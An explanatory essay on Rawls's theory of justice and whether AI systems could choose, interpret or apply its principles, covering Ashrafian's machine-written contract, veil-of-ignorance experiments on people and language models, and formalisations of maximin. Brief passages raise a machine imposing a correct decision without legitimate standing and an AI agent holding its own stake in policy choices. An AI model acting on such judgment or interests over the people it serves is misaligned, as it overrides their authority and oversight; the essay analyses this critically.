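# Should a Just Society Let AI Systems Apply Its Principles of Justice?

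## What are fair principles, and what could an AI do with them?

Principles of justice are the general rules by which a society assigns rights, liberties, opportunities and goods. People need such rules because cooperation leaves everyone better off than working alone would, but each person still prefers a larger share of the proceeds. Much of the modern debate about these rules starts from the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), who published his theory, "justice as fairness", in 1971 and reworked it for the rest of his life. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) calls a society well-ordered when its members all accept the same principles, know that the others accept them, and know that their main institutions generally satisfy them. He admits that existing societies are seldom well-ordered. Even in a society that was, a great deal of work would remain after people had agreed on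 the principles, and some of it looks like work that a machine might do.

Rawls's principles are for the basic structure of society, meaning its political constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. His examples include competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. He begins with these institutions because they shape people's lives from birth. A child of labourers and a child of factory owners face different prospects, and neither has done anything to deserve the difference. Smaller associations, such as a chess club, may need other principles. Rawls also starts by assuming that everyone complies with just institutions, and he postpones the theory of punishment and other questions about how to deal with injustice, so his principles may not directly supply a rule about detention.

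### The original position

To find principles that are fair to everyone, Rawls proposes a thought experiment called the original position, in which parties choose, once and for all, the principles of the society they will live in. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, so no party knows her class, her talents, her idea of a good life, her generation or even her appetite for risk. Because she doesn't know whether she will be rich, for example, she has no reason to tailor the tax code to the rich. The parties neither love nor envy one another. They do know general facts of economics and psychology, and they know that they will want rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which Rawls calls primary goods and which are useful whatever one's plans.

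The veil also rules out bargaining. Nothing distinguishes one party from another, so an argument that convinces one convinces them all, and Rawls concludes that we can view the agreement from the standpoint of a single person picked at random. No one needs to convene a meeting either. Rawls says a person can enter the original position at any time just by reasoning under its restrictions.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives the standard reply, that Rawls meant the thought experiment to draw out what follows from convictions about fairness that people already hold, not to create obligations. This answers Dworkin's objection, but it makes the result only as good as the match between the thought experiment and those convictions. Critics have therefore questioned that match.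 Some complain that the thought experiment leaves out relevant moral reasons, such as benevolence. The libertarian Robert Nozick held that people have property rights before any social cooperation begins, which would mean the parties are dividing up things that already have owners.

### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles, and he gives their final wording in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). The first secures for each person the same adequate scheme of basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for everyone else. He lists these liberties: freedom of thought and conscience, the right to vote and the other political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that belong to the rule of law, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest. Liberty in general has no special standing, and the list omits freedom of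 contract in the laissez-faire sense and the right to own factories.

The second principle governs social and economic inequalities and has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that offices and positions be open to all, and that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have roughly the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The difference principle requires that any remaining inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

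Suppose a society has equal numbers of labourers and entrepreneurs. Under strict equality, everyone can expect an income of 20. With modest incentives for enterprise, labourers can expect 26 and entrepreneurs 40; with large incentives, 24 and 60. The difference principle requires the modest incentives, because labourers do best under them, even though the large ones yield a bigger total. Under a fourth scheme, labourers would get 30 and entrepreneurs 50, but labourers would lose the vote because they might use it to block profitable projects. Rawls rules this scheme out before anyone compares incomes, because he gives the first principle lexical priority, which means that a society must satisfy it before considering the second. Within the second principle, fair opportunity comes before the difference principle in the same way. A society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of the basic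 liberties themselves, as when it restrains speech to protect a fair trial. For Rawls, this priority applies only in circumstances where free institutions could work if people had the political will.

Two misreadings of the difference principle are common enough to mention here. Economists often call it "maximin", a name that Rawls avoids because maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty (pick the option whose worst outcome is best) and his principle is a standard for institutions. The other misreading matters more for machines. By "the least advantaged" Rawls means the people who hold a certain social position, represented by a typical unskilled worker, say. He does not mean particular people with names. Someone deciding how to share out goods among needy persons known to him is, Rawls writes, outside the scope of the principles altogether. So a program that ranks five hundred applicants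 for home care by hardship, and serves the worst off first, is not carrying out the difference principle, however humane its ranking. The principle bears on the laws that set up the care scheme and pay for it. (Whether anyone could turn even that much into a formula is a further difficulty.)

Supporters of other theories would choose different institutions given the same facts. Utilitarians favour whatever institutions produce the greatest total or average well-being, and they would pick the large incentives in the example if well-being rose in proportion to income. Libertarians hold that people's rights over themselves and their property leave the state little or no authority to redistribute. Philosophical republicans want above all to prevent anyone from being subject to another's arbitrary power. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and care much less about how the rest is divided.

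### From principles to cases

Rawls's principles alone don't settle whether a particular widow should get six hours of care a week or ten. To get from principles to such decisions, Rawls proposes a four-stage sequence, which Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *The four-stage sequence*, describe as the procedure that makes his conception "progressively determinate". The parties first choose principles behind the full veil of ignorance. Then, as delegates to a constitutional convention, they learn the general facts about their society, including its resources and political culture, but still nothing about themselves, and design a constitution that protects the basic liberties. Next, as legislators, they use the full range of economic facts to write social and economic policy that meets the standards of fair opportunity and the difference principle. Finally, judges and administrators apply the rules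 to particular cases, with no veil at all. The sequence gives people knowledge as they need it and withholds, for as long as possible, knowledge that would bias them. Its stages are standpoints from which to judge what real parliaments do, rather than a description of how they behave.

We can be surer of the answer at some stages than at others. Violations of equal liberty are often plain from a country's public institutions. Whether an economic policy does the most for the least advantaged is harder to judge because it depends on contested economics, and Rawls concedes that often the best one can say of a law is that it is "at least not clearly unjust".

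The question of whether AI should have a role in justice can be divided into three, based on the stages of the sequence. An AI could *choose* the principles, which is the task of the original position. It could *apply* them by deciding cases under the laws a society has made in their name, which happens at the last stage. Or it could *interpret* them by settling what they mean, which happens at more than one stage. Delegates interpret the principles when they decide what free speech covers, and legislators do so when they decide which group counts as least advantaged. Rawls also has judges interpret the constitution and the laws at the last stage, where administrators apply them.

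Suppose the legislature grants free home care to anyone "unable to live alone safely". An official who finds that a widow cannot wash without help and approves her care is applying the rule. An official who must first decide whether severe loneliness can make living alone unsafe is interpreting it, and the answer will apply to many other people's cases. Most officials routinely do both. A system that sorts thousands of applications will also receive some from severely lonely people, and it will treat them one way or another even if nobody told it how.

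### Right answers and the right to decide

How one would judge a machine at any of these tasks depends on whether there is a correct result to check it against. Rawls uses this distinction to classify procedures. In perfect procedural justice, there is a standard for the fair result and a procedure sure to reach it. For example, when several people want equal slices of a cake, one of them cuts it and takes the last piece. Rawls thinks such cases are rare where much is at stake. A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice, because it should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules achieves this every time. In pure procedural justice, there is no standard apart from the procedure. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets, after which any distribution of the money is fair. A fair lottery for one vacant flat works the same way.

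In a trial, or in a benefits decision that depends on a fact about the claimant, a system that makes fewer mistakes is to that extent a better procedure. In a lottery, a system can't be mistaken about who ought to win, because there is no right winner before the draw. Rawls adds that a pure procedure must actually be carried out. If a computer calculated a division of the cash that fair betting could have produced and then paid it out, that would not make the division fair, since fair betting could have produced almost any division.

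Rawls wants the distribution of income in a just society to be largely a matter of pure procedure. If the basic structure is just, people work and trade within it, and the resulting claims are honoured, then the outcome is just, whatever it is. He thinks there is no answer to the abstract question of whether one way of dividing a given stock of goods among known individuals is better than another. A utilitarian thinks there is always an answer, at least in principle, because the best division is the one that produces the most satisfaction. Utilitarians can therefore much more easily see distribution as a problem for a powerful optimiser. Lawmaking falls somewhere in between. Rawls's principles supply an independent standard for legislation, which makes politics an imperfect procedure, like a trial. But the standard often leaves a range of acceptable policies, and within that range a law is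 just if the legislature has in fact enacted it under a just constitution. If a machine picked an equally good policy from the same range, it would only be a proposal until the legislature enacted it.

Who makes a decision matters separately from what is decided. Suppose a landlord owes a tenant £400 and refuses to pay. A neighbour who knows the law correctly works out the sum, gets hold of the landlord's bank card and uses it to pay her. The tenant now has what she was due, but the neighbour had no right to settle the matter. His decision was just but lacked legitimacy, which is the standing to make decisions that bind other people. A decision can also be legitimate but unjust, as when a proper court convicts an innocent man after a fair trial.

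Rawls separates legitimacy from justice and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, takes legitimacy to be the prior question. Citizens of a free country will never agree about religion or the good life, yet they must all live under one law. On his account, they may properly coerce one another only under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse. That test doesn't depend on who gets the answer right more often, although there are arguments that accuracy should count for more than Rawls allows.

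### Putting a principle into a machine

Engineers can give an AI system a principle in several ways. They can write it as a formula to maximise, such as the expected income of the poorest tenth of households, and have a program search possible tax rates for the one that scores highest. They can also collect examples, such as past rulings or the votes of a few thousand people on invented cases, and train a system to reproduce the pattern and extend it to new cases. More recently, they have been able to state the principle in ordinary words to a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of writing. Given the facts of a case, the model can then produce a judgment with reasons.

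The choice of method largely determines who interprets the principles. With a formula, the programmers interpret them in advance, and anyone who can read the code can see that "least advantaged" has become "poorest tenth by income". With examples, the interpretation is spread across thousands of individual judgments, and perhaps no single person ever held it. With a text, the model does much of the interpreting each time a case comes in, so a government that bought such a system merely to apply its principles would also be relying on it to interpret them.

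## Could an AI choose the principles?

There is an argument that a machine would choose the principles better than people can, although this seems the last of the three tasks one would give it. A party behind Rawls's veil must reason as if she knew nothing about herself, and real people can't fully do this. A banker who imagines that she may turn out to be a cleaner is still influenced by her life as a banker. A computer program has no salary, class or religion to set aside. Hutan Ashrafian, a medical researcher, has argued on these grounds that an AI might write a fairer social contract than people have, and he has sketched how it could do so.

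### A contract written by a machine

Ashrafian begins with an invented country called Aipotue ("eutopia" backwards), whose people live on about 300 islands. The central islanders have long held the wealth and political power. A new president who favours technocracy wins an election by promising an egalitarian constitution free of human bias. For twelve months, a system that combines AI with game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide) analyses all the national data from behind a simulated veil of ignorance. The system produces a social contract, which is followed by new laws and a new social order, and politicians on the neighbouring islands wonder which country will be next.

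Ashrafian prefers Rawls to other philosophers because he thinks Rawls's theory is the easiest to turn into an algorithm. He treats the veil of ignorance as withholding data and the difference principle as maximin. He also thinks present-day AI suits the job better than a future machine with a human-like mind, because that machine might have to forget who it was, while an ordinary program has no identity to forget. He admits that very little of the data governments hold is truly objective, and he calls the use of current AI to govern whole populations technically uncertain. He leaves open who would decide which kinds of life are acceptable and whether humans would have a veto, though he wants any population under such a contract to be able to change the algorithm.

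"Choosing principles" is an odd description of Ashrafian's scheme. In Rawls's argument, the parties compare several candidates, including versions of utilitarianism, and settle on the difference principle. Ashrafian has programmers build that principle into the machine, which then works out which laws and life courses would satisfy it. Rawls gives that work to constitutional delegates and legislators. To choose principles, the machine would have to weigh maximin against its rivals, and Ashrafian doesn't explain how it would do so.

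### Two routes through life

His main worked example shows how much depends on this. He suggests mapping people's lives from birth to death, through stages such as school, work and starting a family, and scoring each life by its burden of ill health. He measures that burden in disability-adjusted life years, which add years lost to early death to years lived with a disability. The program then searches for the best way to distribute a population across the available lives.

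Ashrafian adapts a traffic problem from the economist Arthur Pigou. Everyone travels from birth to death by one of two routes. Route 1 is a wide road, and each person on it bears a burden of 10 however many take it. Route 2 is a short cut that gets worse as more people share its resources. His results follow if the burden on Route 2 is 10 times the share of the population using it. (He puts it at 5 when a quarter of people take it, where this rule gives 2.5.)

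Call the share of people on Route 2 *x*. The average burden is then

10(1 − *x*) + 10*x* · *x* = 10 − 10*x* + 10*x*²

The average is lowest where its slope, −10 + 20*x*, equals zero, which is at *x* = ½. Half the people then bear 10, the other half bear 5, and the average is 7.5. If self-interested people choose for themselves, they keep moving to Route 2, because it is the lighter route as long as anyone remains on Route 1. Eventually everyone is on Route 2 and bears 10. Game theorists call the ratio of the two averages, 10 to 7.5 or 4/3, the price of anarchy. Ashrafian renames it the "veil of ignorance benefit", on the assumption that people who didn't know their own position would agree to the better arrangement.

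| Share on Route 2 | Burden on Route 1 | Burden on Route 2 | Average burden | Burden of the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 2.5 | about 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 9.9 | about 9.9 | 10 |
| 100% | nobody there | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the average improves. The worst-off bear 10 in every row, so plain maximin ranks all the rows equally, including the one where people please themselves. A non-utilitarian could still prefer the even split to that row, because half the people gain and nobody loses. But the 25% and 99% rows also make some people better off and nobody worse off. The even split stands out only because it has the lowest average, which is a utilitarian reason to choose it. A common refinement of maximin breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off person, and then the next. With 100 people, it would send 99 down Route 2 and leave one on Route 1,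 and nearly all of Ashrafian's gain would vanish.

A party behind the veil would favour the even split if she assumed an equal chance of turning out to be anyone and wanted the lowest average burden over those chances. She would then choose 7.5. The economist John Harsanyi used this reasoning to argue for utilitarianism, and Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, concludes from it that not knowing who you are doesn't by itself lead to priority for the worst-off. Rawls blocks the reasoning by denying his parties any basis for estimating the chances, so the number that Ashrafian names after the veil fits Harsanyi's version rather than Rawls's. The road analogy is also misleading, because commuters could take turns on the short cut and each average 7.5, but nobody gets to live a second life on the other route. Nor does anything in the example pass any of the benefit of Route 2 to the people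 on Route 1, as the difference principle would require.

Ashrafian's next step has a more serious problem. He models the worst-off and the rest of society as players in a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. This lets him use John von Neumann's 1928 theorem that, in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee himself equals the least the other can hold him to. On his account, search methods like those in chess programs could then find the just arrangement.

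But Rawls thinks of society as cooperation for mutual benefit, and the difference principle has little use without it. In the earlier example, modest incentives raised both labourers and entrepreneurs above the 20 they had under strict equality. If the total had been fixed at 40, giving one group 26 would have left the other with 14, so the worse-off group would have done best under an equal split of 20 each. The difference principle would therefore allow no inequality in a zero-sum society. Ashrafian also wants his game to have no losers, which is impossible if it is zero-sum.

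Rawls says his two principles are the ones a person would choose if their enemy were going to assign them their place in society. This is roughly a zero-sum game between the chooser and an imaginary enemy, whereas in Ashrafian's game the poor play against everyone else. Rawls also adds that the parties don't suppose such an enemy exists.

### Must the people governed do the choosing?

A better programmer could fix the mathematics, but Bay (2023) argues in *Participation, prediction, and publicity* that even then no contract written by an AI could count as Rawlsian. Rawls credits citizens with two moral powers: a sense of justice, which lets them understand fair terms and act from them, and the capacity to form a view of what is worthwhile in life. He also writes that the terms of cooperation come from an agreement among the people who cooperate, and that everyone has a duty to support and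 further just institutions. Bay infers that the people whom a contract governs must deliberate about it themselves, and that a third party can't dictate it to them, even one they built for the purpose.

Bay adds that parties to a Rawlsian agreement must be free and equal, and that AI agents are neither. They carry out functions that others have given them, and they have no goals of their own. Their lack of a body, a biology and a human history, along with their different forms and levels of intelligence, will always put them on an unequal footing with people. He thinks this rules out even a mixed panel of humans and machines. (He also objects to resting institutions on long-range predictions of behaviour, which would be a difficulty for a machine at any of the three tasks.)

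If these are claims about who may reason in the original position, they are hard to sustain, because the agreement is hypothetical and no one actually takes part in it. The parties are artificial, with no bodies or biographies and no aims except the ones Rawls gave them, so much of what Bay says against AI agents also applies to them. Rawls worked out their agreement by himself, and although people have found many faults in his answer, they seldom object that he didn't consult the rest of the country. His argument would be no worse if a program had used it to reach the same principles.

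The point about equality is also weak because human beings differ in body, history and intelligence too, and Rawls still counts them as equals because they have the two moral powers to a sufficient degree. Differences of the kind Bay lists therefore don't settle who is an equal. In any case, the freedom and equality that matter here are those of the citizens, whom the parties only represent.

Bay's objection is stronger if it concerns authority. Readers were free to reject Rawls's book, but in Aipotue the machine produced a contract and laws followed. The machine might have got the answer right without having any standing to act on it, like the neighbour who settled the landlord's debt with a borrowed bank card. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, has published a related argument about algorithmic decisions: treating people as free means engaging with them as sources of claims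 in their own right, and a system that governs by prediction instead of justification may fail to do this.

Aipotue's citizens had some say, since they elected a president who had promised a new constitution. But they voted for a method before anyone had seen its results, which would determine, among other things, how much their votes would count in future. A referendum on the finished contract would be a much better source of authority. If citizens could read the contract, argue about it and vote it down, the machine would be in roughly the same position as Rawls, and the worry about participation would mostly disappear. Bay himself accepts AI systems that help people deliberate.

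His argument from redundancy starts from Ashrafian's concession that people may change the algorithm. If they choose the changes according to their interests, the contract is no longer Rawlsian. If they choose them by deliberating behind a veil of ignorance, they could deliberate about the contract directly and would not need the machine.

An AI could save citizens work by drafting principles for them to check, because checking is often easier than finding. Many people can follow a proof that they would never have discovered, and citizens might see at once what was unfair in a draft that would have taken them years to write. But if citizens are competent to correct the draft, the contract rests on their judgment, and the draft deserves no extra weight for having come from a machine.

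One part of the choice is also harder for a program than for a person. Rawls's parties have to choose principles they expect to be able to live by once the veil lifts, whatever their place in society. A program won't live under the principles it chooses. It will pay no taxes and need no care, so it can only predict what people could put up with, and the evidence for that prediction has to come from people.

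### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls expected people behind the veil to give priority to the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to choose the highest overall return. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested the question on groups in a laboratory, and described the work in a 1987 article with Cheryl Eavey and a 1992 book, *Choosing Justice*. Participants did not know which income class they would land in, and each group had to agree on a principle of distribution, which then determined what its members were paid. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) summarises the findings as support for a hybrid principle that sets a floor under everyone's welfare and leaves room for maximising above it.

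Neither philosopher's prediction fits this very well. A group that has agreed on the hybrid rule, which is to secure a floor and then maximise the average, still has to agree on the floor, and the labourers' income depends on that choice. In the example of the labourers and entrepreneurs, a floor of 22 means society should adopt the large incentives, which give labourers 24 and entrepreneurs 60. A floor of 25 means it should adopt the modest incentives, which give labourers 26 and entrepreneurs 40.

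Weidinger and her colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, asked the narrower question of which principle people would choose for an AI assistant. They were following up a suggestion that Google DeepMind (2020) had published three years earlier. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people online in Britain and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant was grouped with three bots to harvest trees for a small bonus, and the four players' fields ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had the best fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards. Only those in the fourth study knew when they chose that the other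 players were bots.

A chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), an article for general readers, shows that almost three quarters of the people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. In the small first study, the odds of making that choice were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as in the comparison group. In the two large studies, which Weidinger and colleagues preregistered, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. Participants in the second of these steered a figure around a virtual field in real time, so the effect doesn't depend on reading an abstract description of the game.

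The fifth study complicates this. The researchers replaced the verbal descriptions of the two rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and bar charts showing what each player would get. The veil then had no significant effect, contrary to Gabriel and McKee's statement that the pattern held in all five variations. With only 196 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, these participants could see who would gain and who would lose, but they did not see the phrase "most disadvantaged". In the fourth study, people behind the veil leaned towards the worst-off even though they knew that the other players were bots, which can't be treated unfairly. Both results suggest that the wording accounts for part of the veil's effect, so anyone who drafts principles for a public vote, human or machine, could influence the result through their choice of words.

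Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness. Another theory is that it merely makes them cautious, since any of them might end up in the worst field. In the first study, mentions of fairness in people's own explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, attitudes to risk for 6.5%, and political leanings for even less. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the fairness theory, because people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off is likely to call the choice fair whatever her motive was.

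The results on persistence bear most directly on Rawls's concern about living with a principle afterwards. After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each person a new field and asked which rule she would want in another round. Persistence is most informative among people whose first choice had helped them but would now disadvantage them. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off and then moved from a poor field to a good one. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66% kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil made little difference to participants who had first chosen to maximise and then moved to a poor field, with 29% keeping to the rule in one group and 33% in the other. This is some evidence for Rawls's view that people can stand by a principle that gives priority to the worst-off. However, participants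 had little at stake, because the extra round was hypothetical and the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50. The fourth and fifth studies also found no such difference.

Participants could choose between only two rules, and the floor that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups liked was not an option. The rules also governed only how an assistant shared its help with trees, which is a much narrower matter than a constitution covers. Weidinger and Gabriel told the magazine Nautilus that experiments like theirs cannot determine the principles on their own, and that choosing them requires democratically legitimate means.

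### Language models behind the veil

Ashrafian had game-playing algorithms in mind, while Neuman develops a different argument about language models. Rawls reaches impartiality by removing people's knowledge of who they are. A model trained on a vast range of human writing might approach impartiality differently, because it has absorbed the viewpoints of rich and poor, believers and unbelievers, employers and workers, without being any of them. Neuman calls this a "view from everywhere".

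Literate, affluent and well-connected people produce more of the text that AI models are trained on, much of it in English, and outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups. Developers then train the models further, and may reward answers that sound inclusive and fair. So when a model recommends redistribution, it could be applying the difference principle, but it could also be averaging its sources, echoing the outlook of educated professionals, or repeating the kind of answers its trainers rewarded. All of these can produce much the same prose.

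Neuman proposes telling them apart by giving a model the same problem several times. In one version it has no assigned identity, in another it is rich or poor, and in a third it isn't told which position it will occupy. A fourth version gives it an equal chance of being each person, and here Harsanyi's and Rawls's reasoning may lead to different policies. He would also invent societies of Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model can't rely on what people usually write about familiar groups. Another test describes a society whose historically dominant group is now the poorest. A model that follows the difference principle should favour that group, while one that has only learned which groups usually get sympathy may not.

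Early results suggest that the principles an AI favours depend heavily on which model is asked. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four open-source models about income, social mobility and migration, using surveys based on the veil of ignorance. Phi4 tended towards egalitarian answers, while gemma3 favoured utilitarian or riskier ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones may answer differently. But the split weakens the argument that a machine would choose well because it has no interests. These models had no class or income to protect, and they still disagreed, which Rawls's parties cannot do. An official who picked one of them to choose a society's principles would largely be choosing the principles herself, perhaps without realising it.

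Asking several models to discuss the choice might not cancel out their leanings. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups, and found that the models were more utilitarian in groups. The dilemmas concerned harming some people to benefit a larger number, not dividing income, but the finding means that the size of the panel may affect the verdict. AI systems may also have a stake in the choice. Neuman points out that an AI agent with a lasting role in an organisation may have objectives that some policies serve better than others.

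He concludes that models can advise on a distribution but can't make it legitimate by recommending it. One way to give people a say is to let them vote on what the system proposes. Google DeepMind (2022) trained a system to devise a rule for redistributing money in a group game, aiming to win as many of the players' votes as possible. According to the University of Exeter, whose researchers took part in the study, players preferred its rule to an equal division, to a division in proportion to what each had contributed, and to the rule of a human referee trained for the same job. Popularity among the players is weak evidence that the rule is just, because a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly, but their votes do give it a kind of backing that no calculation could.

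Machines can also help people reach their own agreement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that looks for common ground among people who disagree. It drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and returns the winner of the simulated election. Although the election is simulated, the participants themselves endorsed the system's statements more than those of human mediators.

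## Can a principle of justice be written as instructions for a machine?

Suppose the citizens have agreed on Rawls's difference principle, with or without a machine's help, and now want a program to search for policies that satisfy it. The program needs a formula. Write *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ for how well off each of *n* groups would be under some policy. A utilitarian program picks the policy with the largest sum:

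*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

A maximin program picks the policy with the largest minimum:

min(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ)

Engineers often use the sum or the average without thinking of it as a moral choice. But *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that anyone who optimises a plain average is taking a position on distribution, because a gain counts the same whoever receives it.

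Plain maximin has trouble with ties, as Ashrafian's two routes showed. Suppose one policy gives three groups 13, 15 and 60, and another gives them 13, 15 and 70. Maximin ranks the two equally, while its tie-breaking refinement, often called leximin, prefers the second. A stricter reading, which appears in the notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2021), would reject the second policy because the extra 10 makes the society less equal and does nothing for the worst-off. Rawls's writing supports both readings, so two programmers could accept the same principle and write different code. He states the lexical version himself, but he also writes that, between two people, an equal distribution is preferable unless another distribution makes both better off.

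### Three policies

A larger disagreement concerns who the least advantaged are. Take a society with three groups of equal size, and three policies that would give their members these incomes:

| Policy | Healthy unskilled workers | Disabled unskilled workers | Professionals | Sum | Average of the unskilled | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 15 | 10 |
| Q | 15 | 13 | 60 | 88 | 14 | 13 |
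| R | 14 | 9 | 90 | 113 | 11.5 | 9 |

R has the highest utilitarian sum. The difference principle selects P if the least advantaged are the unskilled as a class, because P gives that class the highest average. It selects Q if disabled workers count as a separate group.

Most people who formalise the principle read it as leximin, so they would choose Q. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) argues that Rawls instead gives priority to the average or total benefit of a least advantaged group that includes more people than the very worst off, which favours P. The paper also shows that this position is hard to hold, because several plausible ways of defining the group lead back to something close to leximin once we require that the rankings never run in a circle (A above B, B above C, C above A). Defining the group by a cut-off leaves more room for averaging.

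Machine-learning researchers face the same choice. One common formula trains a system to reduce the average error of whichever group has the highest average error. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes this as an "inter-group Rawlsian paradigm coupled with intra-group utilitarianism". That description fits P exactly. Policy P gives healthy unskilled workers 5 more than Q does and disabled ones 3 less, and a programmer who averages over the class accepts that trade-off. Treating every individual as a separate group would avoid it, but individual outcomes are harder to measure, and a system fitted to one set of people may work badly for another.

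Rawls simplifies by assuming that everyone's needs fall within a normal range, which keeps disability out of the calculation. A real tax authority can't make that assumption. A programmer can't determine from the mathematics which reading of the principle to use, and whether the programmer has the authority to choose one is a separate question.

### What else the formula leaves open

The table measures advantage by income, while Rawls measures it by primary goods, which also include rights and opportunities. Suppose P pays for a free care service that is worth 4 to each disabled worker but isn't counted in the income figures. Once the program counts it, the worst-off group has 14 under P and 13 under Q, so P is better even on the reading that had favoured Q.

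Rawls thinks his principle requires less measurement than utilitarianism does, because we need only identify the worst-off and know what they would rationally prefer, without comparing how much they gain with how much someone else loses. But this advantage disappears if we average over a class, because we then have to weigh the healthy workers' 5 against the disabled workers' 3.

The time span can change the answer too. Suppose disabled workers' income stays at 13 under Q, while under P it starts at 10 and rises by 1 each year. Their average income under P is 12 over five years, which makes Q better for them, but 14.5 over ten years, which makes P better. A program designed to choose the best option for each year may never find a policy whose benefits come later. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the related result that a system trained to maximise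 the ordinary sum at each step generally misses the fairest result over the whole run.

The same paper applies the fairness formula to what each party can expect, and criticises earlier methods that applied it to the results and then took an average. Suppose two families toss a coin for a flat worth 10. Each can expect 5, so the smaller expectation is 5, but one family is certain to end up with nothing. Rawls also writes of people's expectations. But a lottery that left half the population destitute could pass a test of expectations, so a programmer might reasonably want to check the results as well.

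The program also needs a benchmark to look for changes that benefit everyone. Suppose the society already follows R. A program that considers only reforms from which every group gains will never recommend Q, because the professionals would fall from 90 to 60. Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls measures mutual advantage from an equal division, and rejects measuring it from present holdings in a society where luck has made property very unequal.

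Finally, a programmer may replace lexical priority with a large weight, because weights are easy to optimise, but the two methods can select different policies. If the worst-off group has a weight of 8 and the other two groups each have a weight of 1, Q wins with 8 × 13 + 15 + 60 = 179, against 176 for R and 160 for P. But if R paid professionals 100 instead of 90, it would score 186 and beat Q. A heavier weight only raises the professional pay at which R overtakes Q. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a formula that weights people by rank, from the worst-off upwards, becomes leximin as the ratio of each weight to the next tends to infinity. For a fixed list of policies, some finite weight is large enough to match lexical priority, but the programmer would have to know the list before choosing the weight.

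This matters most for the basic liberties. If a program values the vote at 10 units of income, it will reject a policy that abolishes the vote for a gain of 4 units but accept one that does so for 11. Lexical priority instead requires a constraint under which the program discards every policy that infringes a basic liberty before it compares incomes. Somebody must first specify what counts as an infringement.

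### A principle for the whole society

Rawls calls the difference principle a macro principle, not a micro one, because a person's prospects depend on the joint effect of schools, wages, taxes and the rest of the basic structure. Maximin can be absurd when applied to small choices. John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, one dull and badly paid in New York and the other interesting and well paid in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she must fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York, however small the risk.

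This is a weak objection to the difference principle, because Rawls (1974) had insisted in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the standard for distribution and the rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". But the objection is a good warning to engineers, since a hospital program that always guarded against the worst possible outcome would spend its budget on the most unlikely dangers.

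Even as a standard for distribution, maximin can leave everyone worse off when separate offices apply it. Suppose a housing office can give rural and urban households 4 units of benefit each, or give rural households 3 and urban ones 9. A transport office can also give them 4 each, or give rural households 9 and urban ones 3. Each office chooses the even split because it gives the worse-off group 4 instead of 3, so every household ends up with 8. If both had chosen the uneven option, every household would have had 12.

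The result depends on the two inequalities cancelling out. If both uneven options had favoured urban households, rural ones would have ended up with 6, and the even splits would have protected them. Local maximin is therefore a useful safeguard when the same people lose every time, as poor people often do. Neither office can tell from its own figures whether the inequalities cancel out.

Ulrik Franke described this in 2024 as a missing aggregation property of the difference principle. A reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. Other ideas of fairness have similar problems. Paseau and Saunders show in *Fairness and Aggregation* (2015) that two fair distributions can add up to an unfair one and that two unfair ones can cancel out. Dwork and Ilvento proved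 a similar result for algorithms that score or classify people in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018).

Fair equality of opportunity also changes when it is written into a single program. Rawls's version concerns how people grow up, but a hiring program cannot change the schooling its applicants have already had. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) report in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that researchers have therefore recast it as a rule for judging applicants by talent and motivation, and they test for it by comparing groups' success rates or error rates. Those tests assume that talent and motivation are spread evenly across the groups. That may well be right, but Arif Khan and colleagues worry that expressing such assumptions mathematically hides them even from the engineers who make them.

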